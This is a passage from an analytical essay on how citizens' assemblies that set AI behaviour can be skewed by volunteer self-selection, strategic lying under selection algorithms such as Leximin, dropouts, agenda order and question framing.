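The invitation letter itself may also affect who takes part. Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024), in *Representative Personalities?*, ran a field experiment on invitations to an Austrian assembly. With the standard letter, participants differed from the population in locus of control, which is how far people believe their own actions, rather than luck or other people, determine what happens to them. Locus of control could plausibly affect what someone wants from AI, but organisers don't normally set quotas for it.

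### Whether attitudes to AI get a quota

Like the Snohomish assembly, the North Rhine-Westphalia assembly balanced its panel on demographic traits (age, gender, origin, community size and education) but not on attitudes to AI. On some topics, an organiser could guess how volunteers will lean. People who don't care about climate change, for example, seldom volunteer to discuss it. Volunteers' views on AI are harder to predict, because both enthusiasts and people who fear for their jobs might volunteer. At least two of the Snohomish participants arrived strongly opposed to the technology.

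Some organisers do balance participants' opinions. A British panel on reducing energy demand set quotas for climate concern and political views as well as the usual demographic traits. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) explains that assemblies have seldom selected participants by political views and have been politically unbalanced as a result.

One obstacle to setting quotas for attitudes to AI is that organisers need to know how common each attitude is in the population. A census gives the share of people over 60, but not the share who distrust AI. A survey can estimate that share, and some organisers already run one. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from a Swiss technical university, combines the proposals of 40 citizens with a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. The organiser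 would still have to decide what to ask, because someone who uses a chatbot every day and expects AI to end badly could count as a supporter or a sceptic.

Demographic quotas may not balance a panel's opinions. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested whether they do so for climate concern. They treated 1,151 British survey respondents as a pool, repeatedly drew panels of 40, and measured how far each panel's mix of concern was from the pool's. With a purely random draw, the average error was equivalent to 3.8 of the 40 seats going to people with the wrong level of concern. Quotas on seven demographic traits left it at 3.8. Adding a quota for political party reduced it only to 3.6, even though party and climate concern were moderately correlated. A direct quota on concern reduced it to 1.4.

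The experiment compared its panels with the pool they were drawn from, so the demographic quotas could correct only random variation between small panels. Organisers face a slightly different problem, because their pool may itself be skewed. If people who are worried about AI volunteer more often, a quota on education will offset this to the extent that worry correlates with education. But the correlation would have to be strong for the quota to help much, and the experiment gives little reason to rely on that. An organiser who wants a panel that is balanced on AI should probably ask volunteers for their views on it.

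### The reward for lying

Asking creates its own problem. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a 10-person panel on climate policy, using numbers based on a real case. In the population, 20% of people are less concerned about climate change and 80% are more concerned, so the organiser reserves two seats for the less concerned and eight for the more concerned. The organiser sends letters to 1,000 households and 100 people volunteer, of whom only four are less concerned and 96 are more concerned.

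A concerned volunteer who tells the truth is one of 96 people competing for eight seats and has about an 8% chance of selection. By claiming to be less concerned, the same volunteer becomes one of five people competing for two seats, and the chance rises to 40%. If selected, the volunteer also gives the concerned side a ninth seat, which was meant for someone who disagrees. Nobody can check whether volunteers are stating their real opinions, and anyone could guess which group is short of volunteers.

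The problem gets worse if others lie too. Lying improves a person's chance of selection until 16 of the 96 have done it. Then 20 people are competing for two seats and 80 for eight, so everyone has a 10% chance, and the pool appears to match the population exactly. But only four of the 20 who say they are less concerned really are, so the two reserved seats go to an average of 0.4 genuinely less concerned people. A draw with no quota would select the same number on average, so the quota only makes a one-sided panel look balanced.

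A selection algorithm that corrects an unbalanced pool can limit how much people gain by lying about which group they belong to, but it cannot remove the temptation. If two seats go to a group with four people in the pool, each of them has a 50% chance of selection, while the other 96 people have about 8% each. Someone in the larger group can therefore gain by claiming to belong to the smaller one. Giving everyone an equal chance would remove the temptation, but it would also produce a panel as lopsided as the pool.

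The Good Council had a milder version of the problem. It filled 12 seats from 191 volunteers who called the distribution of wealth fair, and 38 seats from 1,231 who called it unfair. Ignoring the other quotas, their chances of selection were about 6% and 3% respectively. Someone who wanted a wealth tax could therefore have doubled their chance by falsely calling the distribution fair, but they would have gained only three percentage points, compared with 32 in the climate example. Nothing suggests that anyone did this.

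The evidence that people lie to get onto panels is anecdotal. Practitioners have told researchers that people who misreport usually claim to belong to a more marginalised group, choose traits that are hard to check, and act alone (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024, *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*). Baharav and Flanigan add that coordinated lying may become more common if assemblies gain political weight. A panel that set the objectives of a widely used AI model would have considerable political weight.

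Organisers could reduce the temptation to lie to get a seat by having a polling company ask about AI in an ordinary survey, before anyone mentions an assembly. They could then invite some of the respondents and use their earlier answers to fill the quotas. The panel would still be skewed, because it would consist of people who answer surveys, but that skew is perhaps less harmful.

### Leximin and its weakness

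Flanigan and colleagues measure how manipulable a selection rule is in three ways, all of which assume the worst case, in which a coalition of a given size knows the algorithm and the whole pool, and its members can claim any traits. Internal manipulability is the most the coalition can raise any one member's chance of selection. External manipulability is the most it can lower an outsider's chance. Composition manipulability is the largest number of seats, on average, that it can take from any one group. In the climate example, one lie raises the liar's chance by 32 percentage points, lowers the chance of each volunteer who really is less concerned from 50% to 40%, and takes an average of 0.4 seats from their group.

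Many organisers, including those of the Good Council, use an algorithm called Leximin. Among the lotteries that satisfy the quotas, it selects the one that maximises the lowest chance any volunteer has of being chosen, then the second-lowest, and so on. This is an attractive idea of fairness, but it does not limit how high any volunteer's chance can be.

To see how a liar can exploit this, suppose 1,000 people volunteer for a panel of 10 that must include exactly five graduates and exactly five rural residents. The pool has 800 urban graduates, 100 rural graduates, 100 urban non-graduates and no rural non-graduates. The five rural seats have to go to rural graduates, which fills the graduate quota, so the other five seats go to urban non-graduates. The 800 urban graduates have no chance of being selected.

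Now one of them falsely claims to be a rural non-graduate. The quotas leave room for exactly one honest urban graduate if the liar is on the panel, and none otherwise. Leximin raises the lowest selection chances first, so it always puts the liar on the panel.

Recruiting more volunteers in the same proportions would not help. Even with 100,000 of them, the liar would still be the only source of the missing combination and would still be certain of a seat. Flanigan and colleagues use a similar pool to prove that, under Leximin, a lie can raise someone's chance of selection from 0 to 100% however large the pool is. If there were four liars, all four would get seats, along with four honest urban graduates, and a panel that should have had five rural members would have one. Nash Welfare, an alternative rule that maximises the geometric mean of everyone's chances, has the same weakness.

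### Limiting the highest chance

One remedy is to penalise high chances of selection. If *n* volunteers shared *k* seats equally, each would have a chance of *k*/*n*. A p-norm rule raises the gap between each person's chance and *k*/*n* to the power *p*, adds up the results, and chooses the lottery with the smallest total among those that meet the quotas. The power *p* can be any number above 1, and a larger *p* gives more weight to a single big gap relative to many small ones.

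Flanigan and colleagues prove that under such a rule the gain from lying is at most a constant multiple of *k*/*n*^(1−1/*p*). The proof assumes that the pool has enough people of the right kinds and that liars are not too large a share of it. Some lottery then meets the quotas while keeping each person's chance of selection within a constant multiple of *k*/*n*. If its gaps are added up as just described, the *p*-th root of the total is the lottery's score, and it is at most a constant multiple of *n*^(1/*p*) × *k*/*n*, which equals *k*/*n*^(1−1/*p*). The lottery that the rule chooses has a score no higher than this, and no single gap can exceed the score. So each person's chance is also at most a constant multiple of *k*/*n*^(1−1/*p*), and a liar can't gain more than the chance they end up with.

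When *p* is 2, the limit is proportional to 1/√*n*, so the organiser needs four times as many volunteers to halve it. As *p* grows, the limit approaches 1/*n*, and twice as many volunteers are enough. Flanigan and colleagues also show that no rule of this general type can do better than 1/*n*.

They then tested the rules on data from eight real assemblies, with a single liar who could tell the most profitable lie about one trait, claim the most under-represented value of every trait, or copy the existing profile with the best chance of selection. Under the p-norm rules, the gain from the most profitable lie about one trait fell quickly as the pool grew. Leximin and Nash Welfare remained highly manipulable, even by someone who claimed to be under-represented in every way. That strategy is the most worrying in practice, because it requires only a rough idea of who tends to volunteer and no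 access to the software.

Leximin might do better in reality than these results suggest. Flanigan and colleagues enlarged each pool by copying it, so a combination of traits that was missing at the start stayed missing, whereas new recruits would sometimes have it. In the earlier example, up to three honest rural non-graduates would not change the liar's chance of selection, because Leximin would seat all of them every time, but nine would cut it to about 44%.

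However, the p-norm rules have a serious drawback. In all eight datasets, the versions tested gave at least one volunteer no chance of being selected, and it would be hard to tell that person that the lottery was fair.

Flanigan and colleagues also suggest two options that work with any selection algorithm. Organisers can recruit a larger pool, and even doubling it would help substantially. Or they can drop the quotas for traits on which volunteers differ most from the public. On an AI panel, that could easily mean dropping the quota for attitude to AI.

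### Two newer algorithms

Baharav and Flanigan designed a rule called Goldilocks to prevent chances from being either too low or too high. It minimises

highest chance / average chance + γ × (average chance / lowest chance),

where γ sets how much the lowest chance matters, and is normally 1. If the average chance is 10%, the highest 40% and the lowest 5%, the score is 4 + 2 = 6. In seven of nine real datasets, Goldilocks came within 10% of the best possible value for both the highest and the lowest chance. That is a little less impressive than it sounds, because in four of the nine the quotas forced somebody's chance to be 100% under any rule. In the hardest case, the highest chance was 38% above the best possible, but under Leximin it was three and a half times the best possible.

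*Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) presents a maximum-entropy algorithm, which makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. Drawing names at random until a panel met the quotas would achieve the same result but take far too long, so the algorithm counts valid panels instead. It goes through the volunteers one at a time, works out what fraction of the valid panels still possible include that person, and adds them with that probability. When counting with every quota would need too much memory, it counts with some of them and discards any panel it draws that breaks the rest. It drew a panel in 78 of 86 real cases. The eight failures all had quotas on at least eight traits, and most had large panels.

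The pool of 1,000 with the missing rural non-graduates shows how much the rules can differ. Before anyone lies, a truthful urban graduate has no chance of selection under any of them. After one person lies, the chances are as follows.

| Rule | Liar's chance | Chance of each honest urban graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 0.125% |
| Maximum entropy | 68% | 0.086% |
| Goldilocks | 28% | 0.035% |
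| p-norm with very large *p* | 5% | 0.006% |

The selection rules that give honest urban graduates the best chance of selection also give the liar the best chance, because in this pool an honest urban graduate can be selected only if the liar is too. With 10,000 volunteers in the same proportions, the liar's chance falls to 17% under maximum entropy and 9% under Goldilocks, but stays at 100% under Leximin.

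De Azevedo and Gölz prove that, as pools grow, maximum entropy resists lying as well as any rule can, under assumptions like those for the p-norm rules. This guarantee is less useful for small pools, and the ten pools for which they list running times had between 70 and 1,727 volunteers.

The order in the table can reverse with other pools. Across 47 real cases, the volunteer most likely to be selected had an average chance of 91% under maximum entropy, 96% under Goldilocks and almost 98% under Leximin. Under each method, at least half of the cases had a volunteer who was practically certain of a seat.

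Maximum entropy is less fair to the volunteer least likely to be selected, whose chance averaged 3.4%, compared with 8.0% under Leximin and 7.7% under Goldilocks. De Azevedo and Gölz also offer a version that keeps each volunteer's chance under Leximin and is otherwise as random as possible. It is slower, and solved only 48 of the 86 cases. It would also keep Leximin's weakness, since a liar guaranteed a seat under Leximin would still be guaranteed one.

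### How a lottery restrains the organiser

An organiser who can pick the panel can steer the outcome without lying, so a lottery has to constrain the organiser too. One way is to hold the draw in public. The software produces a numbered list of, say, 1,000 panels, the organiser publishes it without names, and a lottery machine picks a number. A volunteer who appears on 30 of the panels can see that their chance of selection is 3%. Baharav and Flanigan found that implementing Goldilocks with such a list hardly changed anyone's chances.

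Maximum entropy is harder to display because it spreads the draw over an enormous number of panels, so any list can only be a sample of them. With 1,000 volunteers and a list of 10,000 panels, someone's chance of being selected from the list could differ from their true chance by up to 2.5 percentage points. That is a big difference if the panel has 50 seats, since the average chance is then only 5%. The draw as a whole is still unbiased because the listed panels are also chosen at random, but the difference could be awkward to explain to a volunteer.

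On the other hand, maximum entropy leaves the organiser less to decide. Many different lotteries can give every volunteer the same individual chance while combining people in different ways. The usual software for Leximin and Goldilocks picks one of these largely arbitrarily, and it contains relatively few panels. An organiser who understood the code could in principle favour a lottery whose panels suited them, without changing anyone's chance of selection. With maximum entropy, the pool and the quotas determine the lottery completely, and organisers have to justify their quotas anyway. Under any rule, someone could still repeat a private draw until they liked the result, so the draw should be public.

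Unpredictability also makes bribery harder. Someone who wants to buy votes on a panel of 50 before the draw might have to pay hundreds of volunteers to reach a handful of members. If the algorithm guarantees one volunteer a seat, the briber needs to pay only that person. This protection ends with the draw, which can be months before the first meeting.

A more random draw can also help balance traits that have no quota. De Azevedo and Gölz removed the quotas for one trait at a time and calculated how often the panel would still satisfy them. For a fair number of traits, the usual versions of Leximin and Goldilocks had no chance of doing so, because their lotteries contained only a few panels and none of those met the removed quotas. Maximum entropy did better. A more random draw therefore gives an organiser who sets no quota for attitudes to AI a better chance of a panel with balanced attitudes,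 but doesn't guarantee one.

### Dropouts

A balanced panel can become unbalanced if people drop out before it meets. The Snohomish assembly lost more than a quarter of the people chosen for it. *Alternates, Assemble!* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found higher dropout rates among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education. Anyone can fall ill, lose a babysitter or be given an extra shift at work, but people with less money find it harder to attend when this happens. They are often the people the quotas were meant to include.

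Organisers usually keep alternates in reserve. Some recruit a whole duplicate panel and pay its members to attend the first day, and others invite extra people from the groups they expect to lose. Assos and colleagues instead use data from earlier assemblies to estimate each panel member's chance of dropping out. They then simulate many possible sets of dropouts and choose the alternates who would, on average, best restore the quotas. On real data, their method gave better representation than the usual methods and needed fewer alternates. It assumes that dropout will follow past patterns, but a divisive assembly on AI might lose different people from one on housing.

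Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2026), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, instead account for expected dropouts in the original draw. Their algorithm chooses a panel that should be about the right size and balance after people leave, while keeping volunteers' chances of selection fairly equal.

Replacing members late can give organisers back the discretion that the lottery removed. When seven members of the British energy panel left partway through, its organisers used market-research recruiters to find people with the missing traits, rather than drawing them from the original lottery. An organiser who wanted to bias a panel could do so less visibly through replacements than at the public draw. Drawing replacements at random from the original pool would be safer, if enough people in it are still willing to take part.

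### What the public counts as representative

Organisers choose traits partly so that people will see someone like themselves on the panel. To find out which traits matter for this, Kalayci and colleagues showed members of the British public pairs of imaginary assembly members with randomly varied traits and asked which would represent them better. For a general-purpose assembly, sharing a political party mattered most by far. For a climate assembly, climate concern mattered most when the profiles left out party. When a second sample of 576 people saw profiles that included both party and climate concern, party came first and climate concern second, ahead of every demographic trait. Age and region usually came next.

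Choosing between two possible representatives is different from judging a whole panel. One respondent wrote, "I couldn't care less about my representative's background". Another doubted that ethnicity, gender or disability mattered for representing them personally, but still wanted those groups on the panel. When asked what else would help, respondents most often suggested qualities such as listening and openness, for which organisers cannot easily set quotas.

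If the same pattern holds for AI, the demographic quotas used in Snohomish and North Rhine-Westphalia leave out the two things people would care about most, political party and views on AI. Both are easy to add to a registration form but also easy to lie about, so an organiser who adds them should avoid Leximin, recruit as large a pool as the budget allows, and publish the number of volunteers in each group.

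## Control of the agenda: which questions and options are put

Even a panel that matches the population on every trait can answer only the questions it is given. Control of the agenda consists of four separate powers. The first is setting the remit, which determines what the panel may discuss, for example how a chatbot should handle political questions but not whether the company should release it. The second is choosing the options within the remit, since the panel can't pick one that isn't listed. The third is choosing the order in which the panel votes on them. The fourth is deciding what counts as a single question, since two ideas can be voted on separately or, as in the Snohomish proposal about replacing staff, together.

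### How the order of votes can pick the winner

Suppose a panel has to decide what a chatbot should do by default when a user asks for its opinion on a political dispute. The chatbot could decline to discuss the matter (*x*), set out the main positions without taking a side (*y*), or give its own view (*z*).

The panel contains three groups of equal size. The first wants the chatbot to influence politics as little as possible, and ranks the options *x*, *y*, *z*. The second wants help thinking the issue through, which a refusal doesn't provide, so it ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*. The third values candour. It would most like to hear the chatbot's view, but prefers an open refusal to a "balanced" summary that might hide a slant, so it ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*.

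Two thirds of the panel prefer *x* to *y*, two thirds prefer *y* to *z*, and two thirds prefer *z* to *x*. The majority's preferences are circular, even though each group's preferences are consistent. If the organiser holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third option always wins. Starting with *x* and *y* therefore selects *z*, starting with *y* and *z* selects *x*, and starting with *x* and *z* selects *y*.

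| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* against *y* | *x* | *x* against *z* | *z*: give its own view |
| *y* against *z* | *y* | *y* against *x* | *x*: decline |
| *z* against *x* | *z* | *z* against *y* | *y*: set out the positions |

The option introduced last always wins, so an organiser who wants a chatbot to refuse can get that result by holding refusal back until the second vote. The organiser could then truthfully write in the final report that two thirds of the panel preferred refusal to the alternative.

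Cycles are normal when options differ in more than one respect, even though voters will rarely split into three exactly equal groups. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, treated policies as points in a space. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever policy is closer to it. For a chatbot, one dimension might be how readily it discusses politics and another how far it adapts to the user's opinions. With two or more dimensions, there is almost never a point that beats or ties every other in a majority vote. McKelvey proved that without such a point, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other, even one that every voter likes less than some alternative. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended this result to much more general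 preferences.

This works only under demanding conditions, which Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) list in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*. The organiser must know everyone's preferences and be free to make as many proposals as necessary, in any order, however much they differ. Voters must choose sincerely in each vote, even between options they find almost equally good.

Feld and colleagues then ask how far an organiser could move the policy even if all this were true. The limit depends on the "yolk", which measures how far the voters are from having an unbeatable centre. In two dimensions, a median line is one with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side, and the yolk is the smallest circle that meets every median line. If the yolk has radius *r* and the current policy is a distance *d* from its centre, then *k* votes can move the policy to a point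 at most *d* + 2*kr* from that centre.

If the yolk has a radius of 1 and the chatbot's current rules are at its centre, an organiser who wants rules 10 units away needs at least five votes. The proposals would have to swing from one side to the other, further each time, and a panel would surely notice that it had endorsed two opposite extremes. Limiting the size of each change makes this harder still. If each proposal must be within 6 units of the last, then once the rules are 10 units out, the next vote can move them only about 0.6 units further from the centre, rather than 2. Moving towards the centre is easier and never takes more than two votes. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small in most real groups, so the theorem exaggerates what an organiser could do.

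### What the experiments found

Charles Plott and Michael Levine came to study agenda influence partly through their flying club, which was about to choose its fleet of aircraft (*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, 1978). Earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Members had strong and conflicting opinions about these, and would settle the matter by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had preferences of their own and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

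They went on to run experiments in which committees eliminated options through a sequence of votes. They concluded that controlling the agenda is enough to control the decision in some circumstances, but that the range of those circumstances was still unknown. According to a follow-up, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), the main limit of these experiments was that committee members could hardly talk to one another. Attempts to apply the theory in complicated real situations suggested that agendas matter there too, but this was weaker evidence than an experiment. A citizens' assembly consists mostly of conversation, so the laboratory result may not apply to it.

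Elimination can defeat a popular option even when there is no cycle. Suppose 40 people rank the chatbot's options *x* (refuse), *y* (set out the positions), *z* (give an opinion), another 30 rank them *z*, *y*, *x*, and 20 put *y* first. Then *y* would beat *x* by 50 votes to 40 and *z* by 60 to 30. Now suppose the organiser first asks whether the chatbot should set out the positions, and leaves the choice between refusal and opinion for later. If people vote for whichever side contains their favourite, 70 vote no and the most widely acceptable option is eliminated.

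However, the trick depends on how people judge a group of options. If they vote to avoid their least favourite instead, all 90 say yes, because everyone who likes refusal most likes opinion least, and vice versa. An organiser therefore has to guess how people will vote as well as what they want, and a few minutes of discussion could be enough for participants to see the danger.

Many target-setting processes don't eliminate options. OpenAI's participants ranked four responses at once, and the Snohomish panel voted yes or no on each recommendation. The order in which items are presented may still matter. In Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, laboratory committees voted on a known series of proposals, and in some cases a chair controlled the order. Members traded votes in ways that favoured early proposals, and chairs arranged the order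 to suit themselves. Other members did little to punish them for it, because chairs repaid support more often than other members did. The anonymous voting in Snohomish would have made such deals hard to enforce, and a random order would remove the chair's advantage.

### Whether deliberation removes cycles

The main reply to McKelvey is that deliberation can make cycles less likely without making people agree. In the chatbot example, suppose discussion leads everyone to place the options on a scale of political involvement, from refusal to a neutral summary to an opinion. The group that most wants an opinion might then prefer the summary to refusal, because it is closer to an opinion, and change its ranking from *z*, *x*, *y* to *z*, *y*, *x*. The summary would then beat each of the other options, whatever the order of the votes.

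Preferences are "single-peaked" when the options can be placed on a line so that everyone has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. The favourite of the person in the middle then beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether deliberation brings preferences closer to this pattern. They used nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of people answer questions, spend a weekend in small groups and sessions with experts, and then answer the same questions again. Participants ranked between three and five options on each of 13 issues, such as how Texas should meet its demand for electricity.

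For each issue, List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. This share rose by an average of about 10 percentage points during the poll. The biggest rise, from 52% to 80%, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue, where the options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. The average rise was 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and 5 points among those who knew less. Agreement about which option was best fell slightly, so people were not simply converging on one answer.

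The rise may not all be due to deliberation, because people might have changed their rankings anyway between the two sets of questions. An experiment within the New Haven poll makes this explanation less likely. Half the participants discussed the tax first and the other half the local airport, and each half's views on the tax became more orderly mainly around the time it discussed the tax.

The effect disappeared on the three issues that had already received the most public attention, which were the New Haven airport, the British monarchy and Australia's choice between a republic and the Queen. AI is also prominent now, but few people have thought much about what a chatbot should do when someone asks about an election, so deliberation may help more there. Many questions about AI also have no natural scale, which is a harder problem. When the Texas polls asked people to rank broad goals,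 such as low cost, a clean environment and a reliable supply, only 42% of participants on average fitted a single line even after deliberating. Honesty, privacy, safety and respect for a user's choices look more like those goals than like degrees of tax sharing.

It is also unclear how much harm there was to prevent. Even before deliberation, some option on each of the 13 issues beat or tied every other in a head-to-head vote, so there was no cycle at the top for an organiser to exploit. But the winning option changed during eight of the 13 deliberations. An organiser who can influence what people hear over the weekend probably has more power than one who can only change the order of the votes.

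A shared scale can even be used to steer the outcome, because whoever picks the theme of the discussion can pick the winner. Suppose that the panel in the chatbot example discusses candour instead of involvement. A neutral summary now seems the least candid option, because it may conceal a slant. Refusal is more candid, since the chatbot at least makes clear that it is holding back, and giving an opinion is the most candid. The third group can keep its original ranking of *z*, *x*, *y*. The second group, which likes the summary best, changes its ranking from *y*, *z*, *x* to *y*, *x*, *z*, and refusal then beats both of the other options. Deliberation removes the cycle under either theme and no group changes its first choice, but the panel chooses the summary after discussing involvement and refusal after discussing candour.

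### Asking for the reasons or for the conclusion

When questions are logically linked, an organiser can change the result by choosing which ones to ask. In the table below, three groups of equal size consider two general claims about AI and a specific rule. Anyone who accepts both claims has to accept the rule.

| | AI should do nothing that sways elections | Giving opinions on candidates sways elections | AI should not give opinions on candidates |
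|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group B | Yes | No | No |
| Group C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group's answers are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two general claims that support the rule while a majority rejects the rule itself. This is called the discursive dilemma. An organiser who wants a reticent chatbot can ask only about the two claims and deduce the rule from them, while one who wants a talkative chatbot can ask only about the rule. Either organiser could publish all their data, and an audit of every vote would find nothing wrong.

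The table follows an example from *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016), in which the chair of a central bank's board wants the board to predict inflation. Most members don't expect prices to rise, so the chair drops the question about inflation and asks instead whether the economy will grow and whether growth would mean inflation. A different majority says yes to each question, and the two answers together imply that there will be inflation.

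Dietrich looks for a way of combining answers that meets three conditions: the group's answers must be consistent, the organiser must not be able to reverse the answer to one question by adding or dropping others, and the organiser must not be able to overturn anything on which all participants agree, even if they agree only by implication. Dietrich proves that with three or more questions, almost the only rule that meets all three is to copy the same participant's answers every time. Majority voting on each question separately fails because the answers can contradict one another, as the table shows.

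Questions that set successively higher thresholds are a useful exception. An organiser could ask whether a chatbot should refuse a request that has at least a 1% chance of causing serious harm, then at least 5%, then at least 10%. Someone who would refuse at 1% would also refuse at 5%, so majority answers to such questions never conflict. Again, this works because everyone judges the questions on the same scale.

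The problem matters for AI because companies question the public at different levels of generality. Anthropic's participants voted mostly on general principles, while OpenAI's participants ranked responses to prompts that the company had picked. A model trained on a list of principles that the public approved one at a time could follow a rule that most of those people would reject. The safest approach is to ask about both the principles and some of their consequences. If the answers conflict, the organiser can show participants the conflict and let them decide what to give up.

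Organisers also have to decide how finely to divide the options, and they can reasonably differ on this. Electricity companies commissioned the Texas polls that List and colleagues studied. One company's list of options had separate entries for new coal and gas plants. The others' lists had a single entry for fossil fuels, so someone who liked gas and hated coal had to give both the same rank. Since the polls covered different regions and their lists differed in other ways, nobody can tell how much this affected the results.

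### The remit and the missing option

Many public votes set one proposal against the current situation. Feld and colleagues note that an organiser's best plan is then to offer only the proposal they like most among those that would win. The worse the current situation is, the more the organiser can get this way. Suppose chatbots can be rated from 0 to 10 for how freely they discuss politics, and the person in the middle of the panel wants a 5. If the current chatbot is a 4, a majority will reject anything above 6. If it is a 1, a majority will accept anything up to almost 9, because that is still slightly closer to 5 than 1 is. A company with a badly designed product can therefore get public approval for nearly any single change it proposes, if voters are offered no other alternative.

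Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic shows how leaving out an option can affect the result. List and colleagues report that participants in a Deliberative Poll held before the vote ranked three options: a president elected by the people, a president appointed by parliament, and keeping the Queen. At the start of the poll, 170 people put an elected president first, 69 an appointed one and 91 the Queen. An elected president would also have beaten each of the other options head to head. But the referendum offered only an appointed president or the Queen, and Australians voted to keep the Queen. Nearly three quarters of the poll's participants had initially preferred some kind of republic.

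After a weekend of deliberation, 209 of the poll's participants ranked the appointed president first and 67 the elected one. A critic could say that the referendum left out the people's favourite, and its designers could reply that it offered what people would have wanted if they had thought about it. The same data give some support to both claims. An organiser who wants to leave out a popular option because informed people would reject it should at least let an informed panel decide whether to reject it.

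In Snohomish County, the dispute was over the panel's remit. The organiser's rule of keeping to what the county directly controls explains why data centres were mostly left out, but not why ending the county's own use of AI was apparently excluded, since the county controls that completely. If the panel had voted on ending it, the proposal might have lost, but the final report could have said how many members supported it. Instead, the report records how the panel wanted the county to use AI, without showing how many members would have preferred that it didn't.

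A company's remit will tend to have the same gap. If the question is how an assistant should behave, participants can't answer that the company should wait a year before releasing it. One remedy would be to let participants vote on the remit at the start and add any question that, say, a quarter of them want. Another is to always include "none of these" as the final option, which takes almost no effort and shows how many participants are dissatisfied with the list.

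### Who else could set the agenda

An obvious way to choose a list of proposals fairly is to have people who disagree compile it. For a Deliberative Poll on reforming American democracy, James Fishkin and colleagues gave this task to a group of liberal and conservative political scientists, according to *Can We Deliberate Please* in Democracy Journal. This guards against partisan bias, but the list may still reflect the interests of the profession. Political scientists of all persuasions tend to be interested in voting systems, while the public may care more about something that no political scientist studies.

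Participants can also set the agenda themselves. The Taiwanese government's Public Digital Innovation Space (PDIS) published an account of a consultation, held in partnership with OpenAI, that used an online tool for ranking competing values such as honesty and harmlessness. The 1,000 Americans surveyed also jointly set the agenda for an online deliberative forum. This takes some of the choice of topics away from the company, but somebody still has to write the first survey, merge similar suggestions and decide how many topics go forward, much as Anthropic's team did.

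A majority of participants can also keep other people's concerns off the agenda. Suppose 60% care most about privacy and 40% about jobs, and the three most popular topics go forward. If each side spreads its votes evenly over three topics of its own, each privacy topic gets 20% of the vote and each jobs topic about 13%, so all three places go to privacy. Giving each side places in proportion to its numbers would avoid this.

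A discussion of *Austria's Climate Citizen Council*, a post on the blog Equality by Lot, includes a proposal to let any party or group of parties with just over a quarter of the seats in parliament put an option to a citizens' jury. In Austria's 183-member parliament, that meant 46 seats, which only the largest party had on its own, so smaller parties would have had to form alliances. An AI company could similarly let any group of just over a quarter of its participants put forward an option. Views with less support would still be left out, but the organiser could no longer exclude a popular one.

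### Open tasks and narrow ones

The blog's contributors also argued about whether citizens should devise solutions or only say yes or no to someone else's. The political theorist Samuel Bagg argues in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* that an open task is easier to rig, even though the organiser hasn't fixed the answers in advance. He considers proposals for legislatures chosen by lottery. Lawmaking has no fixed subject, and each decision affects others through the budget and in other ways. Ordinary people would need years of training to form independent opinions on all of it, he argues, and those who designed the training would have enormous influence.

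Bagg thinks the usual remedies make things worse. Shorter terms would make members more dependent on whoever briefs them. Splitting the work among single-issue panels would leave somebody else to decide which issues matter most, probably out of public view. An elected legislature also leaves that decision partly to the powerful, but political parties at least fight over it publicly.

Bagg would instead give citizens chosen by lot a narrower job, similar to a trial jury's. A "citizen oversight jury" would meet for a few days or weeks to decide whether officials had favoured a private interest over the public in a particular ruling. Lawmakers would define the standard in advance, and openly partisan advocates would argue each side. Outsiders could bring the complaint, so the organiser would have little control over the question or the evidence. Service would be compulsory, which would prevent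 the lopsided volunteer pools that most assemblies start with.

The argument is plausible, but Bagg supports it mainly by reasoning and by analogy with regulators who depend on industry for information, and doesn't test it on juries. The argument also concerns bodies with real power, whereas most consultations on AI only give advice. A panel that a company can ignore is less worth manipulating, though the company may want the panel's approval for publicity.

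Limiting people to a yes-or-no question does not by itself prevent steering. The Australian referendum asked a yes-or-no question, and so does a company with a bad chatbot when it makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Bagg's juries are better protected because they judge a past decision against a fixed standard and the organiser doesn't choose the case. Without those features, narrowing the question only moves power from whoever guides the discussion to whoever writes the proposal.

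Oversight juries also can't replace a process for setting an AI system's aims, because a jury can't find that the system's makers have departed from an aim until someone has set it. But juries could check the people who run such a process. If a participant or a rival company complained that an organiser had left out an option to protect its own product, a jury could hear both sides and decide within a week.

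## Question wording and framing

Organisers can change the results of a deliberation by rewording the questions, even if the panel, the options and their order stay the same. In equivalence framing, the different wordings give people the same facts. For example, an organiser can call a content filter 95% accurate or say that it gets 5% of cases wrong. In emphasis framing, the wordings draw attention to different considerations, such as safety or innovation.

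### When a changed answer is a mistake

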